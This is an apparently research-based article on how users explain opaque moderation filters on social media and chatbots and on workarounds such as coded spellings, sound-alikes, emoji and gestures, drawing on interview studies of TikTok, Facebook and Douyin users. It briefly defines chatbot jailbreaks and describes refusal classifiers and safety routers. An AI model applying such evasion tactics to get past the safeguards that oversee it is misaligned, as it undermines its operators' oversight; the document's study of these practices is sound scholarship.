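# How users explain and work around opaque AI filters

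## What opaque filters, folk theories and workarounds are

An opaque filter is an automated system that blocks, demotes, refuses or reroutes content by rules its users cannot see. Social media platforms run such filters on posts and searches, and AI companies run them on what people type to chatbots and what the chatbots write back. When a filter acts, the company may give the user a reason, a bare notice or nothing. Users then form their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. Many also use workarounds, which are changes to their wording, format or tools meant to get past the filter as they imagine it.

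### A post on its way to readers

Suppose a nurse uploads a short video on how to check a breast for lumps. The simplest filter a platform might apply is a word list. Software compares the caption and hashtags with a set of terms and acts on any match. The nurse may see the video rejected immediately, or only other people may notice the effect. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) recounts that Tumblr once let users post pornographic images and tag them as such, but returned no results to anyone who searched for the tag. Word lists are inexpensive but imprecise. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) mentions activists' calls to action as one kind of content that keyword filters misclassify.

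Most large platforms also use trained classifiers. A classifier is a program that has learned from many labelled examples to give each new item a score, roughly the likelihood that it breaks some rule, and the company acts on items that score above a threshold. If the company removes the item, the nurse will probably get a notice. TikTok promises one for every violation of its guidelines. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) reports that most of the 19 creators interviewed had received at least one, under headings such as adult nudity or harassment. With only a heading like that, the nurse still has to guess which word or frame raised the score.

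Some posts go on to a human moderator, which looks to users like a delay or a restriction. TikTok's guidelines, as Gillespie quotes them, included "videos under review" among the content whose distribution the company might limit. While under review, a video that a moderator will later clear can therefore look like one that TikTok has decided to hold back.

Demotion means that a platform keeps a post up but ranks it lower or leaves it out of recommendations. Facebook announced such a policy in May 2018 and YouTube in January 2019, both for content that comes close to breaking the rules. YouTube later reported that US watch time of this content from recommendations to non-subscribers had fallen by an average of 70%. Gillespie notes that outsiders can hardly confirm this figure because YouTube itself decides what belongs in the category.

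After a demotion, the nurse sees only a low view count, which has many possible causes. The audience may have lost interest, rival uploaders may have drawn it away, or the platform may have changed its ranking for everybody. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, points out that most platforms show uploaders little more than total views and reactions, which isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Removal is much easier to detect, even when a platform tries to conceal it, because all views stop and the nurse can log out or ask a friend to check whether the upload is still visible.

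A platform can also leave the video up and cut off its advertising income. Until 2018, YouTube's payment statements did not break down income by video, so creators usually could not tell whether a particular video had lost its income. YouTube then began to show each video's monetization status. Creators could now compare decisions, and they complained loudly of inconsistency and discrimination.

Users call it a shadowban when a platform demotes or hides their content without telling them. The word once had a narrower meaning. According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, moderators of web forums in the early 2000s dealt with trolls and spammers by making their posts invisible to everyone except the posters themselves. In 2018 Twitter denied shadowbanning but defined it in roughly this older sense, so the denial left open whether the company ranked posts lower without notice. *The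 Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, calls this kind of denial a semantic sleight of hand, but it also grants the sceptics' point that people whose posts flop are tempted to believe in a secret punishment.

### A message on its way to an answer

Suppose a dog owner asks a chatbot which common painkillers are poisonous to dogs. A separate classifier may score the message before the model receives it, and a high score triggers a stock apology or an error. If the message passes, the model may still produce a refusal, a reply that declines all or part of the request. Developers train models to refuse by having people or other models rate sample answers, then making the preferred kind more likely. The company that runs the service can add limits through standing instructions that the user does not see. Yadav and colleagues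 distinguish complete refusals from partial ones, which combine a disclaimer with some real help.

Another classifier may check the reply and can withdraw text that is already on the user's screen. A safety router may also send some messages to a different model, usually a more cautious or weaker one, as OpenAI's does in ChatGPT. The user still gets an answer, perhaps a blander one than usual, and may not notice that another model wrote it.

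So the same apology can come from an input classifier, the model's training or the operator's instructions. Even "I don't know" may be a refusal, or the model may be unable to answer because the developer removed the subject from the training text.

The reason for a refusal is even harder to establish. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate safety from political censorship with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half derived from tweets that platforms or governments had suppressed and half from a collection of topics sensitive in China. They gave seven models these prompts, along with bland versions that only asked whether the model could answer questions about the topic. They counted refusals of the bland versions as censorship because those versions contained nothing harmful, and by that measure most of the models censored something. The method identifies refusals that depend on the topic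 alone, but it cannot distinguish a deliberate political rule from safety training that made a model too cautious. The result describes an older generation of models, all from early 2025 or before.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is harmless content that a filter acts on, and a false negative is content the filter was meant to catch but missed. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a rule, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It catches 900 offending posts and misses 100 (the false negatives), and it flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless posts (the false positives). About 69% of the 2,880 posts it acts on are therefore harmless, even though it classifies about 98% of all posts correctly.

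Raising the threshold helps one group and hurts the other. If the filter now flags only 0.5% of harmless posts but catches only 70% of offending ones, false positives fall to 495 and false negatives rise to 300.

The first set of figures also explains why false beliefs about filters last. Someone who disguises a word in a harmless post will usually see it go through and may credit the disguise, even though 98 of every 100 harmless posts would have gone through without one. To learn whether the disguise made a difference, the writer would have to post both versions many times and compare the results, which hardly anyone has a reason to do.

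### Folk theories, from thermostats to feeds

Psychologists studied such beliefs long before social media existed. The entry on intuitive theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as informal and usually incomplete accounts of how some part of the world works. They are nearly always about causes, they get something wrong, and people tend to keep them even when offered better accounts. People still use these theories to explain past events and predict future ones, often without realising how much the theories leave out.

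The anthropologist Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, gave the classic example of a folk theory. He called a belief "folk" if a social group shares it and people pick it up from daily life or from one another. He called it a "theory" if it uses abstractions that cover many similar situations, allows predictions and guides behaviour. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then 12 people in depth about heating, and found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the heat come out faster.

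Engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but correct, and the valve theory wrong. Two of the 12 people held the valve theory in full, and at least three more held it in part. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. From these findings and a small survey of American students, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

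The study is useful here because it found that the wrong theory, the valve theory, often works. People who hold it turn the dial up in cold weather, which is sensible in many houses because the outlying rooms do get colder. They expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, and it does, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One man who held the correct feedback theory wrongly concluded that turning the heat down at night saved no fuel, because the furnace would have to make up the difference in the morning. The main drawback of the valve theory was that people adjusted the dial much more than they needed to.

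Kempton had less evidence on how belief leads to action. Automatic recorders in 26 New Jersey townhouses had logged thermostat settings every hour, and in one house somebody moved the dial almost every waking hour, as a person who thought the thermostat worked like a valve might. But he could not interview those families, and he admitted that a disagreement over the right temperature could have produced the same record. A later trial, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, found that about a quarter of the households in 47 flats hardly touched their controls, which is consistent with any theory of how the heating works or with having no theory. Researchers who study coded spelling on social media have the same difficulty, because they cannot tell from a spelling what belief led someone to use it.

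Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, took up the idea of folk theories in the 2010s. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users and found ten folk theories of how the site chose what to show them. In *The Algorithm and the User*, DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) compared four definitions of the term. All four describe folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ on whether a folk theory has to be intuitive or name a cause. In this report, a folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works that users form and use to decide what to do.

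Filters are harder to theorise about than thermostats, which anyone can open and which work the same way from year to year. DeVito (2021) observes in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* that platforms change constantly, so users have to keep re-evaluating what they believe about them. A theory that was right may be wrong a few months later, and nothing on the screen will show it.

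### From a belief to a shared practice

If a creator believes TikTok hides videos with the word "lesbian" in the caption, that belief is a folk theory. Acting on it by typing "le$bean" instead is a workaround, even if the filter would not have acted on the ordinary word.

A workaround culture exists when people share workarounds and teach them to newcomers. Some of the creators in Klug, Steen and Yurechko's study had invented their own spellings, while others had copied what they saw on TikTok. Someone who copies a spelling needs no theory beyond the sense that this is how people write there. Shared practice can go much further than spelling. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes fans who build a collective understanding of platform algorithms and use it to coordinate their actions. Their aim is to influence algorithms in general, not just to get past a filter.

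Algospeak, the best-known workaround on social media, consists of substitute words or spellings that people use because they believe an algorithm penalises the ordinary ones. Klug, Steen and Yurechko propose widening the term to include emoji, images and gestures, because several creators in their study used these believing that software reads them less easily. Others in the study did not believe in shadowbans, so they suspected that much algospeak was unnecessary.

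For chatbots, the corresponding term is "jailbreak", an input meant to make a model produce what it would otherwise refuse. The definition doesn't require harm, so it covers both a person who wants dangerous instructions and a dog owner who rewords a harmless question after a mistaken refusal.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Companies defend secrecy mainly on security grounds. A spammer who learns of a penalty can open a new account, or work out the rule by varying the message until it gets through. Leerssen adds that demotion is more complicated to explain than removal, and new enough that disclosure practices may not have caught up. Platforms have also presented demotion as a matter of quality, grouping it with measures against clickbait and repetitive suggestions. On that view, a creator whose video is demoted has no more claim to a notice than one whose video ranks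 low because it is dull. Security is a good reason to keep rules from professional spammers, but a weaker reason to keep them from the nurse, who would obey a clear rule if she could read it. The company alone decides what counts as compliance and what counts as gaming the system. Secrecy can also make the filter less accurate, an effect known in formal models as the "price of opacity".

Users and their advocates object mainly that people cannot appeal a penalty they do not know about. Leerssen considers this worse than an unexplained penalty, which people can at least contest, and he reads the European Union's Digital Services Act as a ban on shadowbanning with limited exceptions. The Latin American media observatory OBSERVACOM objects on free-expression grounds. Its report, *Shadow banning* (2025), cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which holds that expression and its dissemination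 cannot be separated, so letting someone speak while hiding the speech restricts the right itself. Creators make a more practical complaint, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reports that the Online Creators' Association has called on TikTok to explain its moderation policies. The association's co-founder said that people dull their language so as not to offend "all-seeing, all-knowing" gods. Poor explanations also lead users to form inaccurate theories. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, warns that users' accounts of moderation may be false or exaggerated.

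### Kinds of evidence

Interviews are the best source on what people believe and how they came to believe it. They cannot establish whether the belief is true, and a few dozen volunteers cannot show how common it is. Surveys can estimate how common a belief is if the sample resembles the population, but the number of people who think a platform has shadowbanned them may differ from the number it has shadowbanned. Measurements of large collections of posts can show whether a coded spelling is spreading or dying out, but not whether a given writer feared a filter, enjoyed the joke or copied a friend. Users' reports on forums are often the earliest sign of an unannounced change, though people whose messages went through as usual seldom write in.

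To find out whether a theory is right, someone has to test the system. An audit does this from outside by comparing inputs with outputs. Audits work best on blunt measures. Leerssen describes public tools that could immediately check whether Twitter had dropped an account from its search results, whereas a gradual demotion would be much harder to detect. An audit's findings also apply only to the system as it was when tested. Experiments randomly assign people to receive a notice or not, for example, so they can show what effect the notice has, though usually in a setting simpler than a real platform. Formal models work out what would happen if people adapted to a rule they had guessed, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

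## Interview studies of how users explain hidden moderation

People usually form theories about a filter gradually. In interviews, they describe noticing something unexpected on a platform, looking for its cause, and hearing explanations from friends or strangers. Some then test an explanation, and afterwards they revise their theory or use the platform less. People skip steps or return to earlier ones. No single study has followed people through the whole sequence, but two studies cover most of it.

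In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, most of them students, about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose an audience for a post. They then offered extra cards to see whether the arrangement would change.

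In the other study, from 2021, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks in the summer of 2019. They kept journals, drew how their posts reached other people and listed changes they had noticed, and DeVito then interviewed each of them. She chose this group because they can be seriously harmed if a post reaches the wrong audience, for instance if it outs them to their family, so they have good reason to watch for changes.

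Both studies mainly examine how platforms rank posts, so their findings should apply fairly well to demotion. They may apply less well to removals, because a removal notice gives the user at least one official clue.

### How a theory forms

People usually start forming a theory when what happens differs from what they expected. DeVito and Birnholtz's team cite Eslami and colleagues' finding that Facebook users often became aware that their feed was ranked when a close friend's post never appeared in it. Until then, people may explain a missing post without reference to an algorithm, as in the remark that Eslami's paper uses as its title: "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]".

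By 2019 all 25 of DeVito's participants knew that software played some part in what people saw, but they were less good at telling which changes involved it. When DeVito asked about changes to the algorithms, slightly under half of the answers described changes to visible features. A redesign is easier to see than a change in ranking, so users may blame a redesign for a fall in views that happens to coincide with it. One participant, who was getting fewer reactions than five years earlier, suggested two possible causes: "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?"

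People then look for a cause, and most start with what they have seen on the platform itself, as 25 of the 28 participants did in the 2018 interviews. An exchange student in the United States concluded that location could not matter much, because Instagram did not put posts by the student's American friends ahead of posts from friends in Singapore. Another participant inferred that content had to count in the ranking because Facebook had a button for hiding posts with similar content. Others reasoned from the company's interests, like the one who thought that Instagram must favour celebrities because it earns money from them. These inferences are sensible but uncertain. The button shows that Facebook collects users' responses, but not what Facebook does with them.

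DeVito and colleagues also found that people who relied only on the platform scored above average on a measure of internet skills, while those who favoured outside information scored below. The second finding rests on very few people. If 25 of the 28 used the platform as a source, only about three can have relied wholly on friends, relatives and the press.

Half of the participants combined the two. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected Facebook's feed, and became sure of it when a boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, said the same. The Reddit writer may also have inferred it from watching a feed, so the post may not have been the independent confirmation the couple took it for.

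People whose income depends on being seen exchange explanations more systematically. Bishop's *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019), an ethnography of beauty vloggers, uses the term "algorithmic gossip" for theories and strategies that a community develops and shares to stay visible and keep its income steady. This gossip affects which videos the vloggers make and how often they upload, and Bishop regards it as a real source of knowledge about YouTube. In *Algorithmic experts* (2020), Bishop studies people who sell such theories to creators and present themselves as YouTube's adversaries. Unlike a friend passing on a tip, these experts have a financial reason to sound certain.

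Some explanations contain no mechanism. *Precarity, discrimination and (in)visibility*, another ethnography of YouTube creators, records that they variously understand "The Algorithm" as an all-powerful god, a mystery or a black box to open; only the last of these views encourages creators to test how it works.

Users' trials range from tinkering to near-experiments. One participant in the 2018 study, who had recently moved from India, noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags. They began adding hashtags and got more attention, including from the friends back home the posts were meant for. DeVito and Birnholtz's team call such a theory "good enough" because it served its purpose whether or not it was correct, like the valve theory of the thermostat.

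A participant in the 2021 study recruited nine friends to test whether Facebook treats its reaction buttons differently. The group picked five friends outside their circle, five pages and five Facebook groups. Three people used only "like" on posts from these sources, three used only "love", three reacted as they normally would, and one did not react at all. They charted how often the sources appeared in their feeds and concluded that "love" made them appear more often. This was a better test than most users run, since it had comparison groups and a written record. But with at most three people in each group, one person whose feed already showed those sources more often could have produced the result.

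People who suspect a shadowban also test each other's suspicions and report back. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) call this "collaborative algorithm investigation". Even when friends agree that a post is missing, they struggle to establish why.

Users' theories may change after a trial or new information. DeVito and Birnholtz's team judged that 17 of their 28 participants held theories they would readily revise and 8 held rigid ones; they could not classify the other 3. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of Facebook's feed, tripled the number of factors in their theory after seeing extra cards that listed more factors. Another stated a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer pressed. People with rigid theories mostly trusted their own observations and ignored the new cards or gave them low priority. They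 were not refusing a correction, because the interviewers offered no evidence that the platforms used the factors on those cards. For the same reason, participants who added the factors may only have been going along with the interviewer.

How people revise a theory also seems to depend on how detailed it was to begin with. DeVito's 2021 study distinguishes four levels of detail. At the simplest, people know only that some software is at work, which one participant called "internet magic". At the next level, they name a specific effect, such as the platform picking which posts their friends see. More detailed theories list several factors, such as likes and the time of posting, and the most detailed put the factors in order, as in a flowchart. After a change, people at the two simpler levels tended to wait and watch, or to adjust something they already used, such as privacy settings. People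 at the two more detailed levels gathered more information, experimented more, and aimed their adjustments at the algorithm itself. DeVito reports that they largely succeeded, but this finding relies on the participants' own accounts, and a detailed theory can still be wrong.

Whether people adapted depended on their willingness as well as their understanding. Participants described adapting as work, and one allowed at most an hour for each change. They were willing to do the work if the change fitted what DeVito calls "platform spirit", the user's own idea of what a platform is and what it is for. People form this idea from the company's stated mission, its conduct over time and what the site lets them do. Many participants thought Tumblr's ban on adult content violated their idea of the platform, because they had used it to explore their sexuality and find others like themselves.

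One participant left Tumblr altogether but only cut back on Facebook, despite disliking what it had become, because too many important contacts used it. A few participants with detailed theories and strong ties to a platform resisted instead. One believed that Facebook had begun to favour posts from the friends people interact with most, so they looked up neglected friends and liked many of their old posts to send the software contrary signals.

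### Explaining a removal

Surveys and interviews about removals show users going through the same process, but with more anger. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation about their theories of how it works, their feelings towards the platforms and the steps they took to seek redress. West found that moderation affected people far beyond limiting what they could say, and proposes that platforms use it to educate people rather than punish them. Such a system would leave less guesswork for people who had unknowingly broken a rule, but it would do little for those whose posts were wrongly flagged, because all they could learn is that the filter made a mistake.

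For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people from racial, ethnic, gender or sexual minorities who had lost posts or accounts for reasons they disputed. Facebook had removed one transgender man's photographs of his chest surgery as nudity, though he knew its rules make an exception for such photographs. He reasoned that people could not check every post, so software must be doing it, and that the software could not tell permitted images from forbidden ones. His theory fits the facts, but a hurried human moderator could have made the same mistake, and he had no way to find out whether software or a person had removed the photographs.

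Mayworm and colleagues sort the theories they heard into five groups. Some theories concerned algorithms. A Facebook user had gathered from other people's posts that the site favours images and holds back posts on which friends comment "bump" or "boost", so friends who want to help should write a full sentence instead. Other theories concerned the written guidelines, the sincerity of a company's values, or the reasons why a platform had betrayed its spirit. A Black LinkedIn user saw the company offer banners supporting Black Lives Matter, then saw posts about the movement disappear, including her own, and concluded that the support was superficial. After Instagram removed a woman's swimsuit selfie, she noticed that advertisers freely posted similar pictures and decided that Instagram allows such images when somebody pays for them.

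The fifth group consists of theories built from other theories. A TikTok user believed that the company removes harmless videos from small accounts while sparing large ones, and that the large accounts mostly belong to white people. The user concluded that TikTok favours white creators. If both beliefs are true, white creators will do better on average even if the software takes no account of race. Either a deliberate preference for white creators or a preference for popular accounts could produce that outcome, and the company would have to correct each differently.

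Earlier work had found that discouraging theories about a platform worsen people's view of its "platform spirit". In their interviews, Mayworm and colleagues found influence in the other direction too, as people who already thought badly of a platform drew on that view to explain what had happened to their posts. This helps explain why some people hold these theories so firmly. Someone who expects hostility will read an unexplained removal as hostile, which gives them another reason to expect it. That expectation may be reasonable after a string of bad decisions. However, participants reconstructed the order of events in a single conversation, sometimes many months later, so it is hard to be sure whether the theory or the bad opinion of the platform came first.

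Participants trusted their own theories more than the platforms' guidelines, which several found unclear or too changeable to be worth reading. The most common response was to replace words that name an identity with coded ones, as the TikTok creators interviewed for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* did. Others posted less or left the platform. After one mistaken removal, the man with the surgery photographs stopped posting such pictures on Facebook, although the rules allow them. A count of Facebook's errors would not include the permitted pictures he decided not to post.

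Mayworm and colleagues argue that these theories can be valuable even if they are false. Companies could treat them as fault reports and ask users for their theories while testing a new feature. This seems right. A participant from India, for example, thought that Twitter's software missed transphobic slurs in languages other than English, a specific fault the company could look for. The researchers also make a stronger claim, that the existence of such theories is "proof enough" that platforms fail to make marginalised people feel they can take part equally and safely. That follows if the claim is about how people feel.

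Users' theories are weaker as evidence of unequal treatment, because people on opposite sides of a dispute can each believe that a platform favours the other. Tech Policy Press' *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* describes research at the University of Texas at Austin on activists for and against abortion access. Both groups believed that platforms' decisions about content were ideological, and both felt censored. A platform can treat individuals on both sides unfairly, but the two sides can hardly both be right that it favours the other.

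Outside evidence sometimes supports part of a user's theory. One nonbinary participant, whose topless selfie Instagram had removed, theorised that the platform's nudity rules favour cisgender people because cisgender people wrote them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, later overturned the removal of two posts in which trans and nonbinary users were raising money for chest surgery. It also advised Meta to clarify the policy so that it does not impose cisgender norms on other people's bodies. Mayworm and colleagues say this confirms the theory. The decision supports the complaint about the rules, but it does not establish who wrote them or what the writers had in mind.

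### Douyin, where the state has a say

Douyin is the Chinese version of TikTok, and its moderation follows government policy as well as the company's own rules. For *The Virtual Jail*, Shen and Haimson (2025) interviewed 15 queer Douyin creators and 6 queer viewers in the autumn of 2022. Like users elsewhere, they tried to work out how moderation operated from what happened to their posts. One creator's traffic was low while her partner appeared in her videos and rose after they broke up, so she concluded that reviewers identify queer accounts and limit their reach. Another removed a rainbow icon from a video's description, reposted the video and saw it circulate freely. The repost is better evidence, because the break-up probably changed much else about the first creator's videos, but it is still a single pair of posts.

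Douyin creators also test whether a video has been restricted by paying to promote it through a service called Dou+. Creators told the interviewers that a purchase leads to a human review, and that Douyin refuses to promote a video it has already restricted. One said that he always bought promotion to find out whether a video broke the rules, "not for popularity". Without the interview, his purchases would have looked like attempts to gain views. A refusal may not prove that a video was restricted, since Douyin may hold paid promotion to a stricter standard than ordinary posts.

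Appeals can also show creators what to leave out next time. The first notice may be vague. One creator said that some notices list more than 40 guidelines, others name one or two, and others point to the offending part of the video. People who appealed seldom won, but several learned much more about what the problem was. A reviewer sent one creator a screenshot with a rainbow face mask circled. Another creator learned that the problem was the words for homosexuality and coming out.

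Shen and Haimson conclude that Douyin is more open about demotion than Western platforms, which rarely admit to it, and that open censorship may in some ways be preferable to obscure censorship. However, all the participants lived in China, so the evidence about Western platforms comes from other studies. Two participants also still found it hard to tell whether Douyin had demoted their videos.

The explanations also conflicted. Douyin's staff advised one creator to change topics, told a second that queer content was inappropriate on the platform, and told a third that queer topics were allowed if he avoided certain words. Suzor, West and colleagues argue that explaining particular decisions to individuals leaves the larger problem of understanding the system as a whole, and that researchers and journalists need large-scale data to do so. The Douyin replies illustrate this, since the creators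 could not have worked out the rule even by pooling their answers.

Douyin's users differed most clearly from the mostly American participants in Mayworm's study in whom they blamed. The Americans faulted the companies, while Douyin's users tended to blame the government and social attitudes and saw the company as compromising with both. One thought the authorities feared that queer culture would lower the birth rate. Others pointed to 2021, when state media condemned cross-dressing men and transgender women, and Douyin permanently banned a cross-dressing influencer with 2 million followers. The timing fits their theory, but they could not know whether an official had asked for the ban. An audit might show that Douyin demotes videos with rainbow icons, but not who wanted them demoted.

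Some participants accepted the restrictions, partly because they thought the rules also protected queer creators from public hostility. They had learned that Douyin usually tolerates jokes and scenes from daily life, but not intimacy or talk of equal rights, and some felt that queer people who raised political subjects made acceptance harder for the rest. Creators blurred embraces or added notes that a video was only for fun. A transfeminine creator stopped wearing feminine clothes on camera because her videos stayed up more reliably when she presented as male. Knowing the rules made them easier to obey, which helps people who have broken a reasonable rule by accident but does serious harm when a rule targets who someone is.

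The "virtual jail" of the title is the researchers' name for a zone with invisible walls, in which queer videos circulate among queer users. Of the 21 participants, 20 thought that their feeds differed from those of straight people, and they assumed that most straight users never see queer content. The feeds probably do differ, but ordinary personalisation would have the same effect, because recommendation software shows people more of what they already watch. To distinguish invisible walls from personalisation, someone would have to test whether queer videos stay out of a straight user's feed even after that user has shown an interest in them.

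More recent interviews cover other groups and places. *Douyin is taming us* (2026) draws on 14 interviews with feminist creators who have to work around gendered censorship on Douyin. In *Coded Desires*, O'Doherty (2026) interviewed LGBTQ people and cultural creators in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China, and traced the limits on queer expression to commercial pressures as well as to ranking and moderation. When a video fails, a creator in this position could suspect at least the state, the company and the advertisers.

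### Whom the researchers reached

The way researchers recruit participants affects what they hear. Mayworm and colleagues found 6 participants through an earlier survey, 6 through posts on Twitter and 12 through a recruiting service, and they accepted only people who had disagreed with a removal in the past year. Such people are well placed to explain how users develop theories from a grievance. But all 24 saw platforms as biased against marginalised users, which is not surprising given the screening.

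In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users about a removal a few hours after it happened, whether or not they had a complaint. Of these users, 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and Mayworm's screening would have excluded them. The short delay also helps, because people who describe a removal months later may have discussed it with friends and forgotten what they first thought.

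The Douyin sample is probably biased in a different way. Shen and Haimson found 12 of their participants by messaging creators whose queer videos they could see on the platform, which leaves out people whom Douyin had banned or who had given up. The researchers paid for referrals to the other 9. Friends often share explanations, so a theory that several participants offer may have started with one of them.

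DeVito recruited for the 2021 study mainly through Facebook advertisements and ran it in a private Facebook group. She heard from people who had cut back on Facebook but was unlikely to reach those who had left for good, although she wanted to understand leaving too. The 2018 study recruited through flyers on and around a university campus, and its authors warn that the results may not apply to people who are new to social media. All of these studies also depend on people having noticed something. If a platform demotes someone's posts and they blame the lack of response on dull writing, they have no theory about filters to report and no reason to answer an advertisement for a study of them.

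## How coded wording is made and spread on social media

People who think a filter is limiting the reach of their posts often change their wording. The new wording is public, so researchers can count how often it appears as well as ask creators about it.

Coded wording is older than the word "algospeak". Early internet users swapped letters for numbers to get past the word filters of chat rooms and games, as Lorenz (2022) recalls in *Internet ‘algospeak’ is changing our language in real time*, an early newspaper account of algospeak. Chinese internet users built up a large stock of euphemisms to get around keyword censorship. In one of the best-known examples, they called censorship "harmony", after the government's talk of building a harmonious society, and then "river crab", which sounds almost the same in Mandarin. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) describes how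 coded wording in China has since grown from a tactic used by a few people into a routine that extends well beyond politics.

Protecting income was an early reason for English speakers to change their wording. Advertisers withdrew from YouTube in 2017 over unsafe content, and LGBTQ creators said their videos lost advertising income for containing the word "gay". Some creators used the word less or replaced it. Lorenz attributes the later boom in coded wording to the pandemic and to TikTok, which distributes videos mainly through an algorithmic feed. Having followers there does not guarantee an audience, so even casual users began to write with the algorithm in mind.

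### Ways of building a substitute

In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, the linguists Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that TikTok creators alter sound, word structure, meaning, spelling and gesture to avoid words that the platform might penalise. The essay *@lgosp3@k*, by erynn young, sorts these methods into finer categories and explains how audiences decode the coded wording.

Respelling is the simplest method. The writer replaces a letter with a symbol or number, drops the vowels or makes a deliberate typo. The spelling "le$bean" will not match "lesbian" on a word list, but a person easily reads the dollar sign as an "s".

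Sound-alikes are coded words that sound like the words they replace. Creators write "ghey" for "gay" and "seggs" for "sex", and members of the LGBT community have called it the "leg booty" community. Some sound-alikes come from other languages. The French word "phoque" means "seal", so there is no reason to include it in a filter for English swear words, but it sounds like one to English speakers.

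An emoji can stand for a thing it resembles or for a word that sounds like its name. Calhoun gave examples of the first kind in an interview with Yates, *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024). Creators who feared that TikTok would penalise talk about race had many substitutes for the word "white", because so many objects are white. They used emoji of white objects, such as a tooth, or wrote "blank google doc".

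Other creators coin words or use euphemisms. "Unalive", for dying or killing, adds a common prefix to a common adjective, so most readers can work it out on first sight. "Clock app", for TikTok, depends on the reader connecting a clock with ticking.

On video, people can avoid saying a word. Lorenz describes creators who were too nervous to say "white" and held a palm towards the camera instead. Others mouth a word, spell it aloud, or bend a wrist to mean "gay".

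Some workarounds leave the risky material as it is and add something meant to get it past the filter. TikTok creators in ordinary but revealing clothes have written "fake body" on their videos, believing that software will read the label and ignore the skin. They chose "fake body" over "no nudity" because they expected the word "nudity" to trigger the filter.

A substitute can also change by accident. TikTok's text-to-speech feature read "le$bean" as "le dollar bean". According to Calhoun, a lesbian couple's video made the phrase popular, and lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves. They could then use it to show that they belonged, whether or not they were worried about a filter.

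### Passing the filter and reaching the audience

For a substitute to work, the filter has to miss it and the audience has to understand it. These requirements conflict. Respellings are easy to read, but a programmer can have the filter turn every "$" back into an "s" before it checks its list of banned words. A new euphemism is harder for software to match, but readers who have never seen it will also have more trouble understanding it.

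Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators in 2022. One thought TikTok had learned to detect "s3x", so people had to move on to "seggs". Others found that new words such as "unalive" got through more reliably than old words with punctuation inserted. Several then turned to emoji and gestures.

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle publishes news in 32 languages. Its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, said that TikTok sometimes flagged videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team now disguises words with symbols, numbers and asterisks but avoids euphemisms, because these can be specific to one language, culture or group, as she explains in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. Software can detect these disguises more easily, but a news organisation accepts that because it writes for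 a broad audience, whereas members of a small community can teach one another more obscure words.

Lorenz reports that prominent TikTok creators kept shared documents listing hundreds of words they thought the platform penalised, while others kept running tallies of terms they blamed for a video's poor reach. Such lists spread coded wording quickly, but the platform's staff can read them too. The linguist Gretchen McCulloch called the result "a game of whack-a-mole". For this reason, young regards the methods of disguising words as more durable than any particular word, and warns that journalists and researchers who publicise a substitute may help platforms target it.

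In June 2022, Klug's team searched TikTok for 70 well-known coded substitutes to find people to interview. Three of the searches returned no videos, only a reminder of the guidelines or a helpline number. This is direct evidence that TikTok's search software recognised those three phrases, but it does not show that the company demoted videos containing the other 67.

Software has become much better at reading disguised words since those interviews. Zhao's study used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to find altered words in captions and infer the originals, and a platform could do the same. If a stranger can understand a substitute from the rest of the sentence, a current language model probably can too. Filters would then mainly miss substitutes that depend on knowledge shared within a group, which reach the fewest people.

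### What creators gain and lose

Klug's team recruited only people who used algospeak. The researchers searched for videos containing the substitutes, wrote to 198 of the creators and interviewed the 19 who agreed, all of them in the United States, Britain or Canada.

Most of these creators were trying to stop software from misreading harmless videos. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote out the word "harassment", and TikTok removed the video for harassment. When the creator disguised the word, TikTok left the video up. Another said that TikTok had suppressed a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times before an eleventh upload, which used a lot of algospeak, circulated. The disguised wording may explain both successes, but a creator who keeps trying will sometimes succeed for other reasons, such as a different moderator or a better time of day.

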